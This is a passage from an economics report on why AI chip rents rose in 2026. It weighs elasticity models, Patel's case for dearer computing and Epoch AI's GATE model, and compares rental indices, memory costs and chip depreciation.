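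The small share of costs that goes to chips is weak evidence that they would not limit growth. In Binder's model, every machine worker needs a fixed amount of computing, so if the supply of chips stopped growing, the number of machine workers would too. Better software could make up for the lack of new chips. If the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run kept tripling each year, AI labour could keep pace with an economy that doubled every year.

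If software did not improve fast enough, users would bid up the rent on existing chips. A server now rents for about $140,000 a year. On Binder's assumptions, it would do work that people are paid $9 million a year to do, so its rent could rise more than sixtyfold before hiring people became cheaper.

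## Why AI hardware can rise in price before it falls

A shortage of chips raises the rent on existing ones until factories catch up. For most products, factories catch up within a few months or years because demand levels off. But demand for machines that can do any job might keep growing as fast as supply.

### Workers keep their value, but manufactured goods get cheaper

When a country's population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people find new things to do and their labour keeps its value. Economists call the belief that there is only a fixed amount of work the lump of labour fallacy. Manufactured goods are different. If everyone suddenly wanted four times as many socks, the price would jump, but companies would build more factories. A few months later, socks would cost about what they did before, or less if companies had found cheaper ways to make them at the larger scale.

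Byrnes's post *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* describes a conflict between two economic principles. Chips, electricity and robots that can together do any job should stay expensive because there would always be more work for them to do, but they should also become cheap because they are manufactured goods. Byrnes guesses that the computing and electricity for an AI this capable would cost well under 10 cents an hour at today's prices.

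In the market for socks, only supply has to adjust, but in the market for AI workers, demand keeps changing too. Companies profit by making more AI workers when they are expensive, and AI entrepreneurs profit by starting businesses that employ more of them when they are cheap. Byrnes expects supply and demand to keep growing in this way until solar cells and factories cover the Earth, with the price at any time depending on which is responding faster. This implies economic growth far above 100 per cent a year, which conflicts with a third lesson of economic history, that economies do not grow that fast. Byrnes thinks we should give up this lesson rather than the first two.

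Whether the price rises or falls also depends on the units, as the commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and earns $100,000 over its life, after running costs. The economy then grows tenfold, and competition among buyers and sellers leaves the chip both costing and earning $60,000. Its price has doubled in dollars and risen from 30 to 100 per cent of what the chip earns, but has fallen by 80 per cent as a fraction of the whole economy. The two principles contradict each other only if one worker's output stays a roughly constant fraction of the economy. This removes the contradiction, but a company deciding whether to rent a chip next year still needs to know the price in dollars.

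### A simple model of the race

The dollar price depends on how fast demand and supply grow and on how strongly buyers react to price. The price elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. If e stays constant, then

new price / old price = (demand growth / supply growth)^(1/e)

Demand growth here means growth in the amount that buyers would want if the price had not changed.

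| Demand grows | Supply grows | Price change if e = 2 | Price change if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 3-fold | × 1.41 | × 4 |
| 6-fold | 6-fold | × 1 | × 1 |
| 6-fold | 10-fold | × 0.77 | × 0.36 |

In the first row, buyers want twice as many chips as exist, so the price has to rise until demand halves. A rise of 41 per cent is enough if e is 2, but the price must quadruple if e is 0.5. When buyers react weakly to price, a glut also makes the price fall further, as the last row shows.

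The value of e is high for a company that can switch to smaller AI models or put off a project, and low for a laboratory that fears falling behind its rivals. The mix of buyers may change during a boom as price-sensitive customers drop out.

Demand growth is hard to measure too. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold. In the formula, those growth rates would raise the price by 70 per cent a year if e is 2, and almost ninefold if e is 0.5. But the tenfold figure comes mainly from tokens that Google and other companies actually processed, so supply must have kept up. Smaller and more efficient models probably provided much of the extra supply, in which case demand for computing grew more slowly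 than demand for tokens.

The size of the shortage also varies by task. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 could have produced 20 billion tokens a second for short requests to a large open model, but only 500 million for requests with very long inputs, such as those from coding agents. It estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The same chips could therefore be more than enough for answering questions but too few for writing software.

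Supply growth also depends on the unit used to measure it. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) compares the chips sold up to mid-2025 with those sold up to mid-2026. Their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for their peak calculating speed. Agent capacity grew more because newer chips also have more memory and faster connections. If demand grew sixfold and e were 2, the price of running an agent would rise by 14 per cent if supply were measured by agent capacity, and by 52 per cent if it were measured by peak speed. Agent capacity is likely to grow more slowly from now on. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Nvidia's GB300 can run eight times as many agents as the older H200, but that its successor should run only about 2.2 times as many as the GB300.

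### Patel's case for much dearer computing

In July 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the rent on AI chips could rise about fifteenfold if AI learned to do a software engineer's whole job. The argument starts from the gap between Anthropic's revenue, which has been growing tenfold a year, and the computing available to the leading laboratories, which has been growing only threefold. Patel asks what would have to be true if these trends continued, without claiming that they will. After one more year, Anthropic's revenue would reach about $1 trillion, and each unit of computing would have to bring in 3.3 times as much money.

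A laboratory could use more of its chips to serve customers, but it needs them to train its next model. It could also raise its profit margin. Patel thinks Anthropic already keeps more than 80 per cent of the revenue from its best model, so computing costs at most $20 of every $100 in revenue. If revenue rose tenfold and computing costs threefold, computing would cost at most $60 of every $1,000, a margin of at least 94 per cent. Patel doubts that competitors would allow such a high margin, and expects higher computing prices to absorb some of the increase. If the price of computing doubled, for example, the margin would be at least 88 per cent.

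The threefold growth in computing is close to the worldwide rate, which has been about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A single laboratory can grow faster by outbidding other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025, so they could still take much more from other users. At fourfold growth, each unit of computing would need to bring in 2.5 times as much money, compared with 3.3 times at threefold growth.

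Patel breaks the threefold growth in supply into three parts:

1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8 ≈ 3

Better chip technology contributes a factor of 1.4 a year, and new chip factories contribute 1.2. The remaining 1.8 comes from AI companies taking over factory capacity that used to make chips for phones and other devices. This takeover cannot last, because AI already uses much of the capacity. On TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, Patel expects AI's share to rise from 60 to 86 per cent by the end of 2027. After that, the share could grow by only another 16 per cent, even if AI took all the capacity. New factories cannot easily make up the difference, because they need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines to print the finest circuits, and Patel expects the machines to be in short supply until at least 2030.

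Without the factor of 1.8, production would grow only 1.7-fold a year. Growth in the total number of chips in use would slow more gradually, because each year's production would still be large compared with everything made before. If the stock had been tripling every year and no chips wore out, it would grow 2.1-fold in the first year after the change and 1.9-fold in the second.

Demand, meanwhile, could rise sharply. Patel estimates that if one H100 chip could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, or about $28.50 an hour. This is 15 times the market rent when Patel wrote, which was therefore about $1.90 an hour. The estimate could be too low, since a chip can work around the clock.

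### What an extra AI engineer is worth

A commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's essay objected that $250,000 is the value of the work, not the price of the chip. If anyone could buy another H100 at cost, competition would keep the rent low, however valuable the work was. The commenter's example is Bitcoin mining, where miners compete for a fixed total reward, so each new machine lowers the income of all the others until mining barely pays. But AI has no fixed total reward, and the commenter accepts that chip rents can stay high while manufacturers cannot expand. The objection therefore applies mainly after the shortage.

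The value of the work could also fall if there were many AI engineers. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents the world's chips could run. They start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027, because AI chips need this fast memory and its supply limits how many chips companies can make. They convert the shipments into a number of GB300 chips, and then into a number of agents. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports their result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the best models, or billions on efficient open models.

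Working around the clock, 33 million agents would put in as many hours as about 145 million people. The world has roughly 30 million software engineers. If the agents could do the whole job and all worked on software, there would be the equivalent of nearly six times as many engineers as now. The table applies the price formula to them, assuming that demand for software does not grow and that each H100 does one engineer's work.

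| Elasticity of demand for engineers | Yearly value of one engineer's work | Value per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $104,000 | $11.80 |
| 1 | $43,000 | $4.90 |
| 0.5 | $7,000 | $0.84 |

In the first two rows, computing still becomes much more expensive than it was in July 2026. In the last row, a chip is worth less than half of what it rented for then, so its owner would look for another use for it. One commenter guessed that the yearly value might fall to $50,000, which is close to the value in the middle row.

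The number of agents is very uncertain. Epoch AI earlier estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers, or around 100,000 if each needs as much computation as a human brain. It warned against reading either figure as the number of jobs about to disappear, because AI could not yet do everything that people do.

Patel argues that the worry about numbers rests on the lump of labour fallacy. Economists generally find that skilled immigrants do not lower wages in the long run, because a larger workforce can specialise and invent more. Critics reply that immigrants also spend their wages, while AI workers buy nothing. This is only partly convincing, since the owners of the AI can spend or invest what it earns. A bigger difference is speed, because companies could copy a new AI engineer onto every available chip within days, long before anyone had thought of enough new software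 for the copies to write. Other work depends on slow steps outside the computer, such as testing a new drug on patients, which extra engineers would do little to speed up.

Another objection concerns cheap open models, which anyone can download and run. They limit what Anthropic or OpenAI can charge, but they also need chips, so they do not directly limit chip rents. They reduce demand for chips only if they do the same work with less computing. Patel instead expects expensive computing to favour the best models. Suppose a strong model finishes a task in one chip-hour and a weak one takes three. At $2 an hour, the strong model saves $4 of computing, and at $20 it saves $40, so its developer can charge far more for it. In practice, a smaller model may be more efficient for routine work, but on hard problems even a thousand copies of it may fail.

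Patel also points out that forecasts of scarcity have often been wrong. The biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would rise in price between 1980 and 1990, and lost because producers and users adapted. Ehrlich would have won in some other decades. Patel thinks it is safer to bet on rising prices for chips than for metals, because chip supply responds more slowly and chips have fewer substitutes.

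### The cost of expanding quickly

Chip makers can expand somewhat faster if buyers pay enough, by paying for overtime, outbidding each other for equipment and keeping old production lines running. Economists call the extra expense an adjustment cost, which Hanson's model leaves out.

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which includes adjustment costs for both computing and ordinary capital. With the default settings in Epoch AI's documentation, if companies add computing capacity equal to a fraction x of the existing stock in a year, the last unit costs (1 + 2x)³ times as much as it would if they expanded very slowly. If they add the same fraction to the stock of ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, the multiple is only 1 + x.

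| Yearly additions as a share of the stock | Cost of the last unit of computing | Cost of the last unit of ordinary capital |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 1.7 | × 1.1 |
| 30% | × 4.1 | × 1.3 |
| 50% | × 8 | × 1.5 |
| 100% | × 27 | × 2 |

The 2 in the formula is an adjustment time of two years, based on a study of 635 chip factories. These took 1.6 to 2.2 years on average, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. The power of 3 reflects a judgement that chips are harder to scale up than other goods.

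These defaults look too steep. In GATE, 30 per cent of computing capacity wears out each year, so tripling the stock in a year requires additions at a continuous rate of about 140 per cent. The last unit would then cost 55 times the basic price. For an H100, priced at $30,000 in the paper, that would be about $1.6 million. The world's stock has been tripling without buyers paying anything like that. Patel's breakdown suggests this is because taking over factory capacity from phones is much faster than building new factories. Costs could move closer to GATE's assumptions once AI companies have taken most of that capacity.

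GATE has a "social planner" instead of a chip market. This imaginary decision-maker for the whole world divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research, and divides computing between training AI and running it. A computer program searches for the choices that give a typical household the most satisfaction over time. More computing lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest in computing. By default, the planner knows in advance that AI will eventually do every task.

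The planner keeps adding chips until the last one costs as much as it is worth, and in a competitive market this cost would also be the price. A rush to build therefore makes chips expensive, and they become cheaper as the rush slows and technology improves. Suppose additions fall from 100 to 50 per cent of the stock over two and a half years, while better technology halves the basic cost. The cost of the last chip then falls from 27 times the original basic cost to four times.

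Even with these steep costs, the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that workers earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide, so automating their work sooner is worth a great deal. Growth would reach 23 per cent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The hosts of the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* were also startled by the figure.

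Epoch AI then made the model more cautious by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, that investors doubt full automation is possible, and that workers who lose a task to AI cannot move to another. Growth still reaches 12 per cent when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks. With only the first two changes, AI investment falls to about 15 per cent of world output, still far above its real level. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain the gap. They suggest that investors may be spending too little, or that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see.

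In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE's detailed treatment of hardware and software but called some of its assumptions about costs controversial and asked for a better explanation of its adjustment costs. He also criticised its assumption that the degree to which AI and human work complement each other stays fixed, since an AI that begins as an assistant may later become a manager. Potlogea and Ho report that sceptics want GATE to include robots and the slow spread of new technology, while some AI researchers think it underestimates how fast AI could improve its own software. GATE is better evidence that a rush for chips can raise their price than of how much the price would rise.

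### Who collects the extra money

In GATE, a planner allocates resources without paying anyone, so the model cannot show who would profit from a shortage. In a real market, a scarce good can sell for more than it costs to supply. This extra income tends to go to whoever controls the part of the supply chain that is hardest to expand.

Take the chip from earlier that sells for $30,000 and rents for $15,000 a year. A shortage doubles its rent, and buyers expect future rents to be twice as high as well, so the chip is now worth $60,000. Several companies could collect the extra $30,000:

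- A cloud company collects it if the chip's designer, such as Nvidia, still sells at the old price.
- The designer collects it by raising its price to $60,000.
- A memory maker or a foundry (a company that manufactures chips for others, such as TSMC) can take much of it from the designer if its own part is the one in short supply.
- An AI laboratory benefits if it signed a long contract at the old rent, since it can then use a $30,000-a-year chip for $15,000.

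In 2025, memory and packaging were the hardest parts of AI chip production to expand. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor manufacturing. They could get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but there were hardly any other users of this memory or packaging to outbid. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) reports that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Some of this increase may reflect more memory in each chip rather than scarcity.

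The bottleneck can move from memory to chip fabrication. Patel's figure of 60 per cent for the 3-nanometre lines is much higher than 12 per cent because it covers only one of the most advanced processes. If AI takes nearly all of that capacity by the end of 2027, TSMC will be better able to raise its prices. More memory would then do little to lower the rent on a finished chip, and would mainly shift income from memory makers to foundries.

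Who collects the income also affects how long the shortage lasts. A memory maker with several competitors has a reason to build another factory before they do, but a sole supplier may earn more by expanding slowly. A cloud company with a large profit can order more chips but cannot make the scarce part itself.

### When the price turns down

The price starts to fall when supply grows faster than demand, but it returns to its old level only once supply has grown as much as demand since the boom began. The table shows a hypothetical boom with a starting price of 1.

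| Year | Demand grows | Supply grows | Price if e = 2 | Price if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6-fold | 3-fold | 1.41 | 4 |
| 2 | 5-fold | 2-fold | 2.24 | 25 |
| 3 | 3-fold | 3-fold | 2.24 | 25 |
| 4 | 2-fold | 4-fold | 1.58 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 2-fold | 5-fold | 1 | 1 |

Supply grows faster than demand from the fourth year, but computing remains more expensive than at the start until the end of the fifth. If e is 0.5, the price peaks so high that many buyers would probably find ways to use less, which would raise e and bring the price down sooner.

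The purchase price can start falling before the rental price. In the two-year boom described earlier, the chip lost almost half its value in the first year, although its rent had not yet fallen. Falling resale prices could therefore be an early sign of a glut, even while customers are still paying record rents.

More efficient software may not end the shortage. If a task needs half as much chip time, its cost halves at the current rent. If the elasticity of demand for AI work is 2, customers then want four times as much work and need twice as many chips. If the elasticity is 0.5, they want only 1.4 times as much and need 30 per cent fewer chips. Better software would raise the rent on chips in the first case and lower it in the second, though AI work would become cheaper in both.

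Manufacturers would need more EUV machines, memory plants and power, as well as better chips, to increase supply faster than they have recently. A shortage of any one of these could keep rents high. Patel expects computing to become cheap again eventually, when robots can turn sand and copper into computers. Its price should then fall towards the cost of raw materials and tools.

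## What chips, memory and rented computing have cost, up to late 2026

Computing got cheaper for decades before the rents on AI chips rose in 2026. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) estimates that computers improved about tenfold in the century before the Second World War, and that computer power then grew by 55 per cent a year from 1940 to 2001. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* puts the total improvement since people calculated by hand at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the measure. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost of computation has kept falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

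Nordhaus compares a clerk with a pencil to a modern computer by pricing the same calculation on each. Shape of Code's *how has the price of a computer changed over time* (2025) points out that this method works for every kind of computer but ignores storage and the equipment that moves data in and out, which make up most of the cost of some systems. The American consumer price index instead uses hedonic regression, which estimates how much buyers pay for each feature. If a $1,050 laptop replaces a $1,000 one and has extra memory that buyers value at $100, its adjusted price has fallen by 5 per cent. Nordhaus's estimates of the fall in prices are much larger than the official ones.

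### AI chips up to 2025

Epoch AI measures the performance per dollar of AI chips by dividing peak speed by purchase price. It counts a 16-bit calculation as two 8-bit ones, so that a chip does not look faster just because it uses shorter numbers. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 per cent more performance each year after inflation (likely range 36 to 66 per cent). The price of a unit of performance therefore fell by about a third each year, close to the 35 per cent fall in this report's example of a $30,000 chip.

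Nearly all of this fall came from new chip models. Nvidia's A100 dates from 2020. The H100 and H200 belong to its next generation, Hopper, and the B200 and B300 to the one after that, Blackwell. Performance per dollar improved by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell. The H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

The H100 seems to have stopped getting cheaper in 2026. A new one cost about $31,000 in August, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). Spheron (2026), which sells computing, found cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July. These figures may not be comparable with Epoch AI's, which estimate what buyers paid.

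### How rents rose in 2026

Renting an H100 for an hour cost around $8 at the peak in early 2024 and $1.96 in late 2025, according to the consultancy BCG. By April 2026 the price had risen to $2.64. Most people in the industry had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips became common, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

Prices for long contracts rose first. The typical price of a one-year contract for an H100 rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, based on the midpoints of the ranges in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Over the same months, SemiAnalysis' composite index, which combines prices from across the market, stayed at about $2.80. But from February, SemiAnalysis listed H100s rented without a contract as sold out.

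The table shows prices for four chips through 2026. The January prices are from the data firm Silicon Data, as reported in UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). The percentages are from another firm, Ornn, as cited in a post by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The early November prices are Sarı's medians of posted prices. The last column is from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not name its index.

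| Chip | January, per hour | First-quarter low, compared with January | Rise from January to October | Posted price, early November | Index price, 28 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | – | – | 9% | $1.94 | – |
| H100 | Just under $2 | −23% | 35% or 54% | $3.92 | $2.95 |
| H200 | – | – | 143% or 160% | $4.61 | $6.88 |
| B200 | Just under $5 | −23% | 111% or 120% | $7.99 | $9.52 |

The rise was uneven. The H100's rent began to rise sharply only in May. The H200's rent jumped at the end of that month, fell by about a quarter, and then rose again into October.

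### Why the published figures differ

Two news reports on the same a16z data give different figures for the rise in chip rents. iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives rises since January of 9 per cent for the A100, 54 per cent for the H100 and 143 per cent for the H200. Asianet Newsable gives 35 per cent for the H100 and 160 per cent for the H200. It also reports the range of 9 to 143 per cent, but as the gap between actual rents and what they would have been if chips lost value evenly over six years.

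That explains the H100's two figures. A steady decline would have lowered its rent by about 13 per cent between January and mid-October, so a rent 35 per cent above January's level is about 55 per cent above the level that decline would have reached. The actual rise was therefore probably 35 per cent. The same explanation fails for the H200, because a rise of 160 per cent would put its rent about 200 per cent above the level a steady decline would have reached. The H200's rent more than doubled on either reading.

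For the B200, the choice of index matters more. Ornn's price was $2.31 in early March and $4.95 in late April, according to the investor Tom Tunguz. If $2.31 was close to the first-quarter low, Ornn's January price was about $3, far below Silicon Data's figure of almost $5. By August, Silicon Data's price had risen only to between $5.50 and $5.80.

Ornn bases its prices on negotiated transactions, according to BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market*, while Silicon Data uses rental listings, according to a third-party guide, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*. Sellers were probably giving large discounts on the B200 in January. When those discounts disappeared, transaction prices could double while posted prices rose much less.

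EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a similar gap for the H100 in mid-October, with a transaction price of $2.74 an hour and a median advertised price of $3.53. The transaction index gives more weight to large rentals, which often come with discounts. The advertised median came from 36 listings by 34 providers, so a small provider counted about as much as a large one.

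Posted prices can also be too low. In late November the index prices for the H200 and B200 were well above Sarı's posted medians from earlier that month. The later date may explain some of the difference, but Sarı could confirm that chips were available for only 15 per cent of B200 listings, so some of the low prices may have been for chips that customers couldn't rent.

Some sellers have since raised their posted prices. On 1 October the cloud company Nebius raised its price for an H100-hour from $3.85 to $4.50 and for a B200-hour from $7.15 to $8.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Amazon's price for reserved blocks of H100 time rose from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October, according to Joan Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?*.

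### Memory, chip makers' profits and power equipment

Memory prices rose sixfold in the year to May 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026) puts the operating margin of the memory maker SK hynix at 76 per cent, so its operating costs were $24 for every $100 of sales.

The shortage has spread beyond AI chips. Nebius raised its price for ordinary server memory by 41 per cent in October, about twice the percentage rise in its prices for AI chips. Phones and PCs need memory too. If a phone maker had to pay the whole sixfold increase on memory that used to cost $20, the phone's parts would cost $100 more.

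Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $75.2 billion in the three months to April 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's chip data show that Google's TPU v6e, valued at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, delivers 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 at the price Nvidia charges. The gap reflects differences between the chips as well as Nvidia's profit margin, so it is only an indirect sign of how large that margin is.

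Power equipment has long waiting lists. In November 2025, Blockworks' *Friday charts* reported that gas turbines took five to seven years to build and that their makers had no free capacity until at least 2030. New chips can't run without electricity, so these delays make chips that are already plugged in more valuable.

This may help explain why the H100's rent has risen by about half since January while its purchase price has risen much less, if at all. The rent pays for a chip in a working data centre, and the data centre may be the scarcer part. Another explanation is that buyers expect the high rents to be temporary. At $2.95 an hour, an H100 in constant use brings in almost $26,000 a year, most of the price of a new card. If buyers expected that income to last, they should be willing to pay much more for a card, even after paying for the server, building and electricity.

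### Large contracts and loans against chips

Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell chips, according to Dwarkesh Patel's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*. That is about $11.20 per chip-hour, roughly twice the market rent when Patel wrote in July. Patel argues that laboratories will pay extra for large, secure clusters to protect their models and their customers' data. But by late November the index price was $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300, so most of Google's premium had disappeared.

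Customers with contracts from 2025 still pay that year's low rents, but cloud companies can charge them more when the contracts end. In late 2025, before the shortage, customers of the cloud company CoreWeave were renewing H100 contracts at only 5 per cent below the original price, according to a16z's *Charts of the Week*.

Cloud companies often borrow to buy chips, using the chips and their customers' contracts as security. BCG explains that lenders are cautious about both because new chips arrive about every two years and reduce the value of old ones, and the contracts are often with only one or two customers. Lenders therefore lend a smaller share of the chips' value and charge higher interest. BCG estimates that a reliable market in future chip rents and resale values would save data-centre companies about $26 billion a year in borrowing costs.

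Credit was still available in 2026. Nebius borrowed about $775 million in July against its chips and contracts, and Elon Musk said SpaceX had secured $40 billion of debt to buy chips and expand its data centres.

### How long an AI chip keeps its value

Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life in their accounts. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) gives the example of a $15 billion data centre, which costs $2.7 billion a year if spread over 5.5 years and $3.75 billion a year if spread over four. In January 2025, Meta raised the expected life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which added $2.59 billion to that year's profit.

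The investor Michael Burry accused large cloud companies of understating their costs by assuming that their chips would stay useful for too long. In late 2025 the rental market seemed to support him. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argued that if older chips stayed useful for years, their rental prices should reflect it, and that the available prices did not. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said of the company's older Hopper chips that once their successor, Blackwell, was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away".

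Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year before. If Meta had bought one for $30,000 three years earlier and depreciated it evenly over 5.5 years, its book value would be about $13,600, less than half the price of a new one. Used H100s sell for less than new ones, and Spheron reports that second-hand prices had fallen somewhat by July as more Blackwell chips arrived.

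DSHR's Blog (2026) argues that old chips make money because customers cannot get enough new ones. High rents today therefore do not prove that chips last longer, and if the blog is right, old chips could lose their value quickly once the shortage ends. Despite the shortage, the median rent in Sarı's data for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60.

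### Why AI work became cheaper while chips became dearer

The price of a fixed piece of AI work has fallen much faster than the price of a calculation ever did. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest model able to reach each score at each date, on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It accounts for both the number of tokens the model uses and the price per token.

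*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. By comparison, the price of computing fell about 1.5-fold a year between 1940 and 2001, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

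For AI answers to become 13 times cheaper while chip rents rise by half, each answer must use about a twentieth of the chip time, if sellers' profit margins stay the same. SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell chips in May 2026 could produce 30 times as many tokens per second as Hopper chips a year earlier, because of better software and hardware. Even if a Blackwell chip rents for $9.52 an hour and the Hopper chip rented for $1.96, each token costs about a sixth as much. Smaller models that reach the same score with less calculation can account for the rest of the fall in price.

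Part of the fall may come from competition. On average across the five tests, costs fall by 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reaches a score, but by only 32 per cent a quarter two years later, which is still a nearly fivefold fall each year. Pplware mentions that the first company to reach a new level may charge a high price until rivals catch up, though Roodman's report does not test this explanation.

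Few customers save this much. They don't always switch when a cheaper model appears. Developers may also train models specifically for the tests. And many customers want the newest models, which can be expensive. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, according to Tunguz.

Customers have also used their savings to buy more AI. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, recently handled 125 times as many tokens a week as in January 2025, according to Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*. That figure overstates the growth of the whole market because some customers came from other services. Growth like this can push up chip rents even as each token needs less chip time.

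### Useful AI, an investment boom or a shortage of parts

Several facts suggest that rents rose because AI became more useful. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In April the company began charging business customers by the token instead of a flat fee, and BCG reports that Anthropic linked the change to the shortage of computing. In September the data firm SMM reported that a leading Chinese AI app was making free users wait a week once they reached their limit, while H100 rents in China were rising. These companies were short of chips both to serve customers and to train new models.

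Tunguz adds that each major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in the B200's rental price. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because new models come out so often (every 41 days, by Galaxy's count) that almost any jump would come soon after a release.

Other facts fit an investment boom. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested $208.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Westenberg. BCG reports that customers had reserved about 92 per cent of new data-centre capacity before it was built, yet some businesses used as little as 5 per cent of the capacity of their AI chips. They kept the unused capacity because they feared being unable to get chips later. If that fear faded, they could release many chips at once. Rents can also fall while AI is improving rapidly, as the H100's did by three quarters between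 early 2024 and late 2025.

Rents for computing have risen because demand has grown even faster than the supply of chips, and a shortage of parts has made the rise worse. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing faster still in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Higher interest rates explain little of the rise directly. Rates would have to go up by about 29 percentage points to add a dollar an hour to the rent on a $30,000 chip, or by about 15 points if the server and building doubled the amount borrowed. Tight credit could have a larger effect by stopping companies from building data centres, but investment has been growing quickly.

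These causes would leave different patterns in prices over the next few years.

| Main cause | Rents as supply grows | Long contracts, compared with current rents | Prices of used chips | Sales of new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More useful AI | Stay high | About as high, or higher | Rise with rents | Keep growing |
| Investment boom | Fall when investment slows | Lower, if buyers expect a fall | Rise less than rents, then drop | Grow, then drop |
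| Shortage of parts | Fall when the parts become plentiful | Lower | Rise less than rents | Grow slowly until the shortage ends |
| Tight credit | Fall when credit eases | Lower | Fall, because buyers cannot borrow | Fall |

So far the evidence from long contracts is mixed. Google agreed to pay SpaceX about twice the market rent, which suggests it did not expect chips to become cheap soon. But Sarı found a median of $5.02 an hour for B300s that customers reserved in advance, compared with $9.32 without a commitment. A seller who accepts just over half the current price for a longer contract probably expects rents to fall. The two medians come from different groups of sellers, so the true discount may be smaller.

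Futures could provide a clearer test, because their prices would show what traders expect a chip to rent for in a year or two. In May, Ornn and the exchange company ICE announced plans for contracts tied to the rents of several chips, including the H100 and H200, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). The strongest evidence for lasting scarcity would be an H100 that still rents for about $3 after the supply of newer chips has more than doubled again and businesses have given up the chips they now hold idle.

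## How the price of computing limits human wages

If a computer can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $5, no employer needs to pay a bookkeeper $60 for it. So the cheaper chips get, the less employers need to pay people whose work AI can do. How far wages fall also depends on what other work people can find and whether they can still afford the tools, land and energy they work with.

### What it costs to replace an hour of work

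Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, derives a ceiling on pay for any task that AI and people can both do:

wage ≤ AI hours per human hour × chip-hours per AI hour × rent per chip-hour

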